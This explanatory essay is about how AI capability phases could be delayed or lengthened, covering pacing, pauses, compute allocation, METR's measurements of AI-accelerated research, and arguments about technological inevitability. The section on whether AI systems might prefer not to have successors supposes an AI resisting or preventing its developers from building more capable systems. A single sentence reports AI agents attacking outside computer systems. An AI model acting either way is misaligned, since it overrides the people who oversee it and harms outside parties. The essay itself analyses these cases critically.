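# Shifting the timing and duration of AI capability phases

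## What it means to shift the timing or duration of an AI capability phase

An AI capability phase is a period when the most capable AI systems are between two stated levels of ability. In one phase, they might be worse than skilled people at most intellectual jobs. In another, they might do those jobs about as well (human-level AI), and in a later one they might greatly exceed the best humans in virtually every domain (superintelligence). The timing of a phase is the date it begins, and its duration is how long it lasts.

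Whether anyone can change the timing or duration of a phase became a practical question in 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the slowing should begin. The "frontier" here means the most capable AI systems in existence, released or not, and the work on their successors.

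A phase needs a defined start and end, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has defined two milestones for this that later modelling work has used. In the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project. If the project dismissed its human coders and gave the AI 5% of its compute, coding would go as fast as it did when humans worked without AI. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system passes the group's test for this if, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. The time between the two milestones is the takeoff period. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), the group uses 1.5 years as an example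 of how long this period lasts at full speed, and stresses how unsure it is of that number.

### Postponing a phase and stretching it

A phase's timing and duration can change separately. Suppose chips run short some years before human-level AI, and companies' compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI) stays flat for two years before growing again at its old rate. The Automated Coder is delayed, though perhaps by less than two years, because researchers keep finding better methods with the chips they have. When it arrives, the leading company has about as much compute as it would have had at that stage without the shortage. AI systems then take over research about as quickly, so the human-level phase starts later but lasts about as long.

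If chips stay plentiful but a government lets companies use only older models for AI research, the phase may begin close to its original date but last longer. The AI Futures Project suggests a version in which only models that finished training at least nine months earlier may help. While AI adds modestly to research, losing the newest models slows progress only slightly. Once AI does most of the research, the phase lasts longer because every new model must wait nine months before it can help build the next. This is consistent with the group's modelling, in which the rule allows faster progress at low levels of ability and slower progress at high ones than requiring minimum shares of compute for customers and safety work.

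Most real measures change both the timing and the duration of a phase. The AI Futures Project expects early restraint to delay the Automated Coder more than it lengthens the takeoff period. A lasting slowdown in compute growth, unlike a temporary shortage, both postpones phases and lengthens them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies the "time horizon" of AI agents, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a given success rate. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones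 are delayed more, so the gaps between milestones widen.

That result depends on the paper's stated assumption that compute for experiments, not research labour, limits the discovery of better methods. If AI systems could speed up their own improvement without more chips, the same slowdown would gain less time.

### What drives progress

Compute is the easiest driver to measure. The compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to figures the economist Li Gan uses in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Algorithmic progress means better methods that achieve the same ability with less compute, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at roughly 3.5-fold a year. AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do the research that produces better AI systems, is the most contested driver because it feeds back on itself.

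Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts them into one formula for the takeoff period:

pace of progress = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is a company's total compute, and x is the share that goes into capability research. F is the ability of its best model, on a scale from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. The exponent ε represents diminishing returns. Gan sets it at one half, so four times the research compute doubles the pace of progress. The factor φ(F) represents automation, and Gan lets it grow tenfold over the takeoff period. There is no separate term for better methods because they are part of what research produces.

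The share x matters because a company divides its compute among serving customers, capability research to make stronger models, and safety research to make models less likely to cause harm, so compute used for one is unavailable for the others. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", and takes as its reference case a company that gives 50% to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. It also cites one frontier company whose 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. A rule or a change of strategy could therefore redirect a good deal of research compute. By Gan's formula, however, cutting the capability research share from 50% to 5% lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to about 33, because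 total compute keeps growing and returns to research compute diminish.

Automation could make later phases shorter than earlier ones. At full speed in Gan's model, the four quarters of the climb take roughly 11, 4, 2 and 1 months. Because progress speeds up, an older-models rule stretches a phase more than it postpones one. A nine-month-old model is about 17% less productive in research than the newest at the Automated Coder, and about 85% less productive at the end of the full-speed path, though the gap would be smaller once the rule itself had slowed progress. Under Gan's formula, a phase can also move without changing length. A company that starts a year late, with four times the compute, can reach every milestone exactly a year late by giving research one eighth of its compute instead of one half. If it goes back to one half, it moves faster than it would have if it had started on time,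 and the delay shrinks.

Gan assumes the tenfold growth in research productivity, though, and the acceleration follows largely from that assumption. The AI Futures Project breaks the process into stages. AI first takes over coding, then acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them, and then improves itself without human researchers. Good ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, but better taste gets more from each experiment, and whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is larger. In the group's December 2025 median case, if only taste improves, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in 38% of its simulations. Growing compute pushes towards acceleration in either case.

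The measurements that could settle this are new. *TasteVal* (2026) compares the research taste of AI systems with that of human experts, but only on tasks that fit on a single chip, and its forecasts assume that progress on those tasks carries over to frontier research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, limits its forecast in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) to the time before takeoff, because its model does not separate taste from software engineering. Forecasting when a phase begins is to some extent a different problem from forecasting how long it lasts.

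### Which phase are the systems of late 2026 in?

The idea of a phase treats ability as one quantity that rises. This fits current systems badly, because one system can be above the human level in mathematics, around it in software and below it in reading a picture. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026), which covered the proof, also called AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that OpenAI's research agents carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days, but rarely do the high-level planning. The best systems also still fail at some visual tasks that people find easy.

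Not every ability improves with each release. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197* (2026), judged OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many kinds of everyday usefulness. Henry Papadatos, director of the French organisation SaferAI, had made a related point about "artificial general intelligence", the usual name for a single threshold. He told The Guardian that the term made sense when systems only played chess or Go, but that it means less now that systems are already fairly general. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 relayed his remarks in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu*.

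The idea of a "human-level phase" still works if one names the tasks, so anyone who proposes to prolong it has to specify which tasks AI performs at human level. The Automated Coder milestone concerns one occupation, so a system with uneven abilities can reach it. Top-expert-dominating AI requires virtually all cognitive tasks, so its arrival depends on the system's weakest abilities. Uneven ability therefore delays the end of the takeoff period, and a system may far exceed people in dangerous skills well before the period formally ends.

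When a phase appears to begin also depends on which systems are counted. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), observed that the public models alone are consistent with one jump and an otherwise unchanged rate. The acceleration is clear only when the company's unreleased models are included, so a phase can begin inside a company months before outsiders can date it.

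### The path that would have occurred otherwise

Shifting a phase means making it begin or end on a different date than it otherwise would have. Gan defines the delay at a given level of ability as the number of months later a company reaches that level than it would have at full speed. This delay can be calculated in a model that includes both paths, but it can't be measured directly in the real world because only one path happens.

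Forecasts have to stand in for the path AI development would otherwise have taken, and they are useful for this only if they state their assumptions. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) assumed no slowdown by governments or companies and no serious supply chain disruptions. The AI Futures Project was less clear until its August 2026 update, which made its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, some of its forecasters had already assumed this, while the project's documentation implied the opposite.

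Even a clearly stated baseline changes a lot. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028 in about three months. In December 2025 the same group had made its dates for full coding automation three to five years later, more because it had improved its model than because of new evidence. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a forecast of AI time horizons made in mid-January already looked too cautious by early March. A policy that delayed a capability by a year would be hard to detect against revisions of this size.

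The observed path of AI development already includes a little restraint and automation, so it is no longer a record of unrestrained human work. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI paused some of its training work in 2026 after its agents attacked outside computer systems. The AI Futures Project used to treat the current pace as the pace that human researchers would manage alone, but dropped that approximation because AI now contributes too much. Any estimate of how many months a measure delays a phase comes from a model, and it is more trustworthy when the measure acts on something countable, such as chips, than when it acts on ideas or intentions.

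### Pacing, pauses, bans and steering

Pacing means deliberately slowing the improvement of the most capable AI systems, though Amodei writes that it "does not mean halting model training". Companies would take the time they need to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used that time for safety work.

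A pause is a period in which the most capable systems do not improve at all. The best-known request for one came in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A strict pause is hard to specify. The AI Futures Project describes one in which companies must spend all their compute on serving outside customers, but acknowledges that companies could still stockpile training data beforehand and that human researchers would keep making models cheaper to run. A pause before the Automated Coder postpones the takeoff period, while a pause during the takeoff period lengthens it.

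Under a permanent ban, the phase beyond the banned level never begins, so the current phase has no end. The ban has to hold indefinitely, while a pause has to hold only for its term. Someone can support pacing without supporting either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls both stopping and pausing "infeasible and undesirable" but asks for speed limits that would keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

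Steering changes which kind of AI gets built, but may not change when it arrives. Gan points out that if a company gets extra compute for safety research by giving its customers less, it still reaches each level of capability on schedule, but knows more about safety when it does. If it takes the same compute from capability research, it also reaches each level later. Some steering slows progress as a side effect. For example, the AI Futures Project would like companies to agree on safer algorithms even where these are ten times less efficient. Months of delay are therefore a poor measure of steering, since a policy can make the next phase safer without changing when it starts.

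## Why human-level systems stay in use, and what pushes developers past them

AI systems that work about as well as skilled people could stay in use for decades even if the human-level phase lasts only a year or two. A phase ends when the most capable systems pass its upper limit, regardless of which systems most customers use. Strong sales of human-level AI are therefore not evidence that it will remain the most capable AI. Those sales may even shorten the phase, because developers can use the revenue to build more capable systems.

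### Why customers keep using human-level AI

Beyond a certain point, most people wouldn't notice a better model. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) relayed reporting by The Information that OpenAI's improvements increasingly don't matter to the average ChatGPT user, because existing models already handle ordinary questions. When several systems can do a job properly, buyers can choose between them on price.

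That price was already low in mid-2023, when the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt calculated that GPT-4 cost about $0.60 for as much text as a person could type in an hour, roughly 5% of the minimum wage in rich countries. Prices have dropped much further since. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for four hundredths of a cent a question. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year.

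The cost of finished work probably falls more slowly than the cost of answers to test questions. One reader of Roodman and Bye's post objected that a business also pays for retries, checking, and the person who signs off on the result. Another asked how much of the price drop comes from investors, who have covered AI companies' losses.

Falling prices are more likely to keep a level of ability in use than any particular model. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, points out that frontier models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. In November 2026, for example, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Even customers happy with Astra's ability had a good reason to switch. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is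 crashing* similarly argues that sellers can't count on customers' loyalty when something cheaper and better is always a few months away.

Some businesses will keep an old model because replacing it would mean repeating much of the work of adapting it to their data, building software around it and learning where it goes wrong. Downloadable models are easier to keep because customers run them themselves, so the developer can't shut them down as it can a model it hosts. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting downloadable Chinese models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. According to The Record, the chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and warned that removing the models later would take years.

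Heavy use of existing systems might slow frontier development by occupying chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, treats something similar as a form of pacing. In its version, if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, the government would encourage companies to move compute and staff towards serving customers, building applications or making AI safer.

Demand for human-level AI slows research only if it takes up more chips than it pays for, and customers alone haven't slowed research so far. Serving them takes only a minority of compute spending in the company accounts that Gan cites, and it earns money for more chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the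 first part of 2026.

### Does learning from people stop at the human level?

Customers may be unable to keep frontier AI at the human level, but the way developers train it might keep it there. Cotton-Barratt made this argument about language models in 2023.

He starts from the fact that developers train a language model to predict the next word in text people have written, so as it improves, its output looks more and more like capable human writing. In his view, a model that gets good at explaining physics or composing poems does so by reproducing the kinds of things that people good at physics or poetry would write.

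Cotton-Barratt thinks the human level is special for abilities that AI systems learn by copying people, because it is the level of the original. Better imitation should bring smaller gains as models approach the best human work. For abilities that don't come from copying, such as how efficiently a system learns a language, he accepts the common argument that nothing is special about the human level, so a system that improves quickly towards it should carry on quickly past it.

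Going further requires methods other than imitation. Developers can train the model to succeed at tasks, which Cotton-Barratt calls finetuning. They can also build software around it, known as scaffolding, that splits a problem into steps and lets the model check and revise its own answers. He thought either method could eventually lead to superintelligence, but that both would probably progress more slowly than imitation had.

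Finally, he expected research to be among the hardest jobs to automate, along with what he calls executive capacity, the ability to decide how the world should change and make it happen. Both involve holding complex situations in mind, and it can take a long time to learn whether a decision was good. AI would take over parts of these jobs first, and for a while teams of people and AI would do considerably better than AI alone. He guessed that near-full automation was 5 to 15 years away. He thought the length of this team period could matter a great deal, especially its later part, when research would already be many times more efficient.

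A commenter objected that predicting human text perfectly would require superintelligence. The text also includes things no person worked out unaided, such as the output of statistical software, so a model that only predicts what comes next would still have to exceed people at some tasks. Cotton-Barratt had already granted that an ideal predictor would need rich models of the people it was predicting, and would probably know a lot about the world that nobody had written down. He replied that his claim was that the trend bends near the human level, because the mechanism that drove it stops working and others, probably slower, have to take over. He had never meant that larger language models can't do anything superhuman.

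Developers did change methods, much as he expected, but the new method turned out to be faster. From 2024 they built "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, and trained them partly by rewarding correct answers on tasks a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. Epoch AI, the research group behind Roodman and Bye's price figures, compared four measures of AI progress in April 2026 and found strong evidence that three had sped up since 2023. The best explanation was that reasoning models had made a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. The group warns that several other curves fit any single measure about as well, but these results don't look like a slowdown near the human level.

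AI has most clearly passed the human level in mathematics. The community behind Lean, a language for formal proofs, certified the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude can't have copied it from an earlier proof, because none existed. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so developers can reward a model for finding proofs that no human example contains. Cotton-Barratt partly anticipated this, as he expected software to pass the human level relatively early because success there is easy to measure.

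His argument holds up better for work that can't be checked automatically. AI lags in writing and high-level research planning, and IFP warns that gains on checkable problems may not transfer to messier work. If so, the human-level phase could last longest in those jobs, which test-based measures of progress would tend to miss.

The team period he predicted also seems to have arrived. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's staff, research was going faster mainly because AI assisted people, and much less because it contributed on its own. By Anthropic's estimate, which relies on ratings from its own models, Claude led almost none of the company's research early in 2026 and about a quarter by August, under human supervision. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of this trend, in which Claude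 leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. METR's simple forecast puts 99% automation around 2032. Both forecasts imply that the team period will be short unless somebody decides to prolong it.

To influence what comes after imitation, Cotton-Barratt suggested that developers could agree not to train AI agents hard for effectiveness at open-ended goals, and instead give them their goals and plans through scaffolding, in text that people can read. He proposed this for safety and thought developers might accept some loss of efficiency for it. Such an agreement would probably also slow progress past the human level, since it would rule out some of the training that takes models there.

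### Why developers want a better model

The price of a given level of AI ability falls fastest when that level is new. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls by 66% a quarter at first, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better engineering remove it. Their data track the lowest price at each moment, not profits, so this is only a possible explanation. If it's right, a developer that stops improving its models will soon have rivals selling the same ability for a fraction of the price.

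If a company kept its models at the same level and its prices fell 13-fold a year, it would have to sell 13 times as much each year just to keep its revenue steady. It might manage this for a while. Cotton-Barratt thought that cheap AI would multiply demand for expert advice many times over before it levelled off, and that demand for software might keep growing for longer. AI companies' revenue has risen while prices fell steeply, but they were also releasing better models, so the growth doesn't show that revenue would have risen if the models had stayed at the same level.

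Costs have the same effect. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites an estimate that the cost of training a frontier language model has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, while matching an old model has become cheap. Developers therefore have to earn more from each generation than from the last to recover its cost.

Anthropic is one example. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, about twelve times that of a year earlier, according to Fortune's account of its November filing. But quarter-on-quarter growth had slowed from about 144% to about 47%, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million. It had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

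These commitments require growth, which is hard to sustain when the product's price keeps falling sharply. More capable models aren't strictly necessary, since selling far more of the current ones would also pay for the commitments. Much of the industry has made similar bets on future demand. Anthropic's public shareholders will have almost no say in how it is run, but they could sell their shares if growth stalled, and a company with bills this large may need to raise more money. Rivalry between states adds to the pressure, and growing profits could make a pause harder to secure later.

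Even if every customer were content with human-level AI, a developer would still have reason to build a stronger model if it expected that model to speed up its own research. Anthropic's latest gains in research speed came from models it hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026. This incentive grows as AI does more of the research, and its current strength depends on how much AI is really speeding up that work.

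### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR's assessment is the most detailed attempt to measure this from inside a company. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, with access to test scores for unreleased models, data on training compute, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. METR based its main published figure on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

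METR is less certain than that interval implies, and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3. It also redid the calculation with different statistical methods, tests and selections of models. The results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that almost every version came out near two.

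METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. It thinks other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One reason to suspect AI is that the acceleration started at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. Another comes from interviews, in which one researcher told METR that the team was finding promising directions only because people could throw ten ideas at Claude and see which worked.

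Employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls, saying the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

Counts of computer code have a similar problem. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a note that METR (2026) published in July, Thomas Kwa asked what this implies about researchers' total output. Suppose that they used to spend half their time coding, and that in the standard Cobb-Douglas model of production, coding and other work can partly replace each other:

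total output = (coding output)^0.5 × (other output)^0.5

An eightfold rise in code then multiplies total output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8, if the other half of the work stays the same. Kwa concluded that researchers' output had more than doubled under every model he tried, provided the new code was as good as the old.

Much of the argument depends on that proviso. If coding and other work can't replace each other at all, researchers who use their time well could at most double their code, however fast coding becomes. An eightfold rise would then suggest that much of the extra code had little value. One commenter described something close to this, with teams testing more product ideas but finding good ones about as often as before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Even if researchers' output did double, progress might not, because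 experiments also need chips.

The published scores have several other possible explanations. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Claude Mythos, one of the models behind the rise, came from a much larger training run, which tends to produce a one-off jump. After allowing for that, he thinks the scores show progress about 1.4 times as fast. METR also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. According to Rodriguez, METR thinks this could mean that Anthropic was catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but was convinced after checking it against public data.

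The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's rate didn't roughly double until late 2025. The two companies may have gone through the same change about a year apart. If so, coding agents need not have caused Anthropic's speedup, just as nobody thinks they caused OpenAI's. This would also help explain why, as IFP notes, Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration across the industry as of August 2026 while Anthropic's tests did.

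This seriously challenges part of METR's reasoning. Rodriguez reports that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. OpenAI's faster rate also lasted, without much help from AI agents, so a lasting change isn't enough to identify AI as the cause. Over the next year, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at the new, steady rate if the company has only caught up in training reasoning models, but they should rise faster still if AI is doing more and more of the research.

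Test scores may overstate or understate AI's real progress. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and, according to Infobae, thinks its index could exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI to argue that it handles much shorter tasks in real work than test trends suggest. He writes that from June to October, the length of real task that AI completed 80% of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly than well-known forecasts had predicted. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because the company hasn't published comparable figures, so he doesn't contradict METR's estimate directly. But if he's right, a doubling on test scores means less for the date of full automation than it seems to. Test scores can also miss progress. METR points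 out that AI's scores in mathematics haven't accelerated much, while AI has been solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

Outsiders can't settle these disputes, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable concern for anyone who wants to slow the frontier, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's commercial position, as McCandlish acknowledged. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris answers critics of the test scores by saying that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion,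 only the part Anthropic left in. He may be right, but readers have to trust METR on the rest. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it depends on. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but Anthropic decides how much access it gets.

The measured acceleration affects what Anthropic has promised to do. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in the company's safety policy. Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the reason. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development more closely. Its public risk report in August estimated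 the acceleration at less than double. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In November, Anthropic first told investors that it might soon meet the threshold, and then that it had, based largely on what it expected from future models.

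The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. If a rule takes effect at an exact rate of progress, people can therefore dispute when it applies, and the company holding the data has the most say. Anthropic partly avoids this problem by counting expected progress as well as observed progress, so it doesn't have to wait until the acceleration is beyond doubt.

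Acceleration so far also doesn't show that AI research will speed itself up indefinitely. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will fully automate its own research sooner, and moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating once it has. Such a self-sustaining loop would require each improvement in AI to add enough research effort to bring the next improvement faster, even with a fixed supply of chips. Earlier automation would make the Automated Coder arrive sooner, while a strong loop would shorten the takeoff period that follows. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in compute, data or ideas that would stop progress within a year, but its view changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident.

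### Could AI systems prefer not to have successors?

If AI systems come to have aims of their own, they might not share their developers' interest in building more capable systems. A human-level system that wanted its aims to last would face much the same problem as people do, because a more capable successor might not share those aims. If it couldn't find a reliable way to pass them on, it might warn against building the successor or try to prevent it. Either response could prolong the human-level phase even if companies' incentives didn't change.

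For this to happen, controlling a successor would have to be hard even for a human-level AI that thinks much faster than people. Developers would also have to heed the warnings, but they could ignore them or train the next version not to give them. An AI that could force developers to stop would be powerful enough to take other decisions away from humans too, so this is a poor thing to rely on for safety. At Anthropic, meanwhile, Claude is doing a growing share of the work of building its successors.

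## Whether technologies arrive on a schedule nobody controls

Pressures this strong lead many people to conclude that nobody can change when more capable AI arrives. A reader of the economist Robin Hanson's blog, commenting on Overcoming Bias' *This time is always different* (2026), called AI research "too distributed, too accessible, and too potentially valuable" for any politician to stop. Spelled out, the argument goes:

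1. People will want any technology that is valuable enough.
2. Many independent groups can build it.
3. If one group abstains, another will go ahead.
4. Restraint therefore changes who builds the technology, and hardly changes when.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom once conjectured that unless science and technology effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, cites this as a close relative of the view she argues against. The conjecture gives no dates, so it could be true even if people delayed a technology by fifty years.

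In passages Grace quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, guessed that if the most careful companies held back, another would build a catastrophic system about a year later. He also guessed that two years after the leader could build one, five others could too. He meant this as a reason for despair, but a delay of a year or two could double the length of a full-speed takeoff period, which lasts only 1.5 years in the AI Futures Project's example.

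### Does every valuable technology find a builder?

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, points out that people often don't pursue valuable technologies. Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

Nobody is neglecting AI in this way, so penicillin is weak evidence about it. A better reason for doubt is that demand for a technology depends on what people expect it to do, and a machine that will probably kill its maker is worthless to its maker. People everywhere avoid eating sand without any agreement to do so, and Grace thinks that if advanced AI is that dangerous, good information could achieve much of what a treaty would.

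Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI, argued in a comment on Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025) that a company acting in its own interest already takes into account much of what matters to everyone else, because extinction would kill its engineers and investors too and the benefits of AI would spread widely. On his view, companies appear to be racing because they estimate the risks and benefits differently from their critics.

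That leaves out most of the people at risk. A founder who accepts a 5% chance of death in return for enormous wealth and influence also accepts it for eight billion other people, who get a much smaller share of the reward. Evidence of danger should still reduce demand for more capable AI, but the evidence would have to be stronger than if companies bore all the harm themselves.

### How many groups would make the same discovery?

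The classic evidence that inventions don't depend on particular inventors comes from the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, who in 1922 listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place.

A list of famous simultaneous discoveries shows that they happen, but not how often. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy looked for studies that also count discoveries made by only one team. One of the best covers structural biology, where researchers deposit their protein models in a shared database before publication, so rival teams' work is visible. About 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. A 1966 survey of scientists implies a similar risk of being beaten to a result, around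 2.5% per project.

Clancy then asks what would happen if the discoverer had dropped the idea. If somebody else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is between 54% and 67%, so most dropped ideas would stay unpublished for at least that long. Important ideas attract far more people, though, and if the yearly chance is 10%, the chance of a 20-year gap falls to 12%.

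Even if the remaining groups together had a 10% chance of success each year, one group's restraint would typically delay a technology by six to seven years. For the delay to be only a year, they would need about a 50% chance each year.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, make a stronger case for inevitability. They took 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced an earlier work, meaning that later researchers cited the new paper without citing the work it built on, and grouped them by the work they displaced. Many earlier works were displaced by several papers, and a few by a great many. For example, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each reworked Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of proof, a year apart.

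Two papers that share a predecessor are not necessarily independent, however. The paper also uses the structure of DNA as an example, crediting it separately to Watson and Crick and to Franklin and Gosling, though Watson and Crick relied on Franklin's data. Li and colleagues accept that funding and infrastructure shape how and when breakthroughs arrive.

Frontier AI is close to the case where duplication is most likely, because everyone knows the prize is large and thousands of people are looking for the same improvements. Allan Dafoe, who studied the history of technology before joining Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the main insights behind neural networks came long before they had much effect, because computing was too expensive. Once computing is cheap enough, any doctoral student can stumble on the same method. The price and supply of computing therefore largely determine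 when each breakthrough is likely to happen. Because chips are made in factories, their supply may be easier to control than the spread of ideas.

### Does competition leave anyone a choice?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society. Social constructivists, who oppose this view, study inventions closely and find people making choices and holding competing ideas of what a bicycle or an aeroplane should be. Dafoe thinks both can be right at different scales. A single group can refuse a useful technology, but if another group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger, those who refused eventually have to follow or lose out.

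Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. The government brought gunmakers under central control and, in his account, paid them not to make guns. In 1853 American steamships arrived with cannon, and within a few decades Japan had industrialised. Historians have since found that Japanese villagers kept many guns for hunting and protecting crops, so the country didn't forget firearms as completely as Dafoe's account suggests. Still, Japan's weapons fell far behind the West's.

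Dafoe tells the story to show competition taking a choice away, but the delay lasted more than two centuries. The sea protected Japan for most of that time, while AI companies have rivals a few months behind them.

People who think a technology is unavoidable may help make it so. Dotson (2015) examines how citizens come to hold this belief and why it is bad for democracy. Dafoe answers that people who want to shape history need a realistic idea of where they can do so, or they will waste their effort where competition cancels it out.

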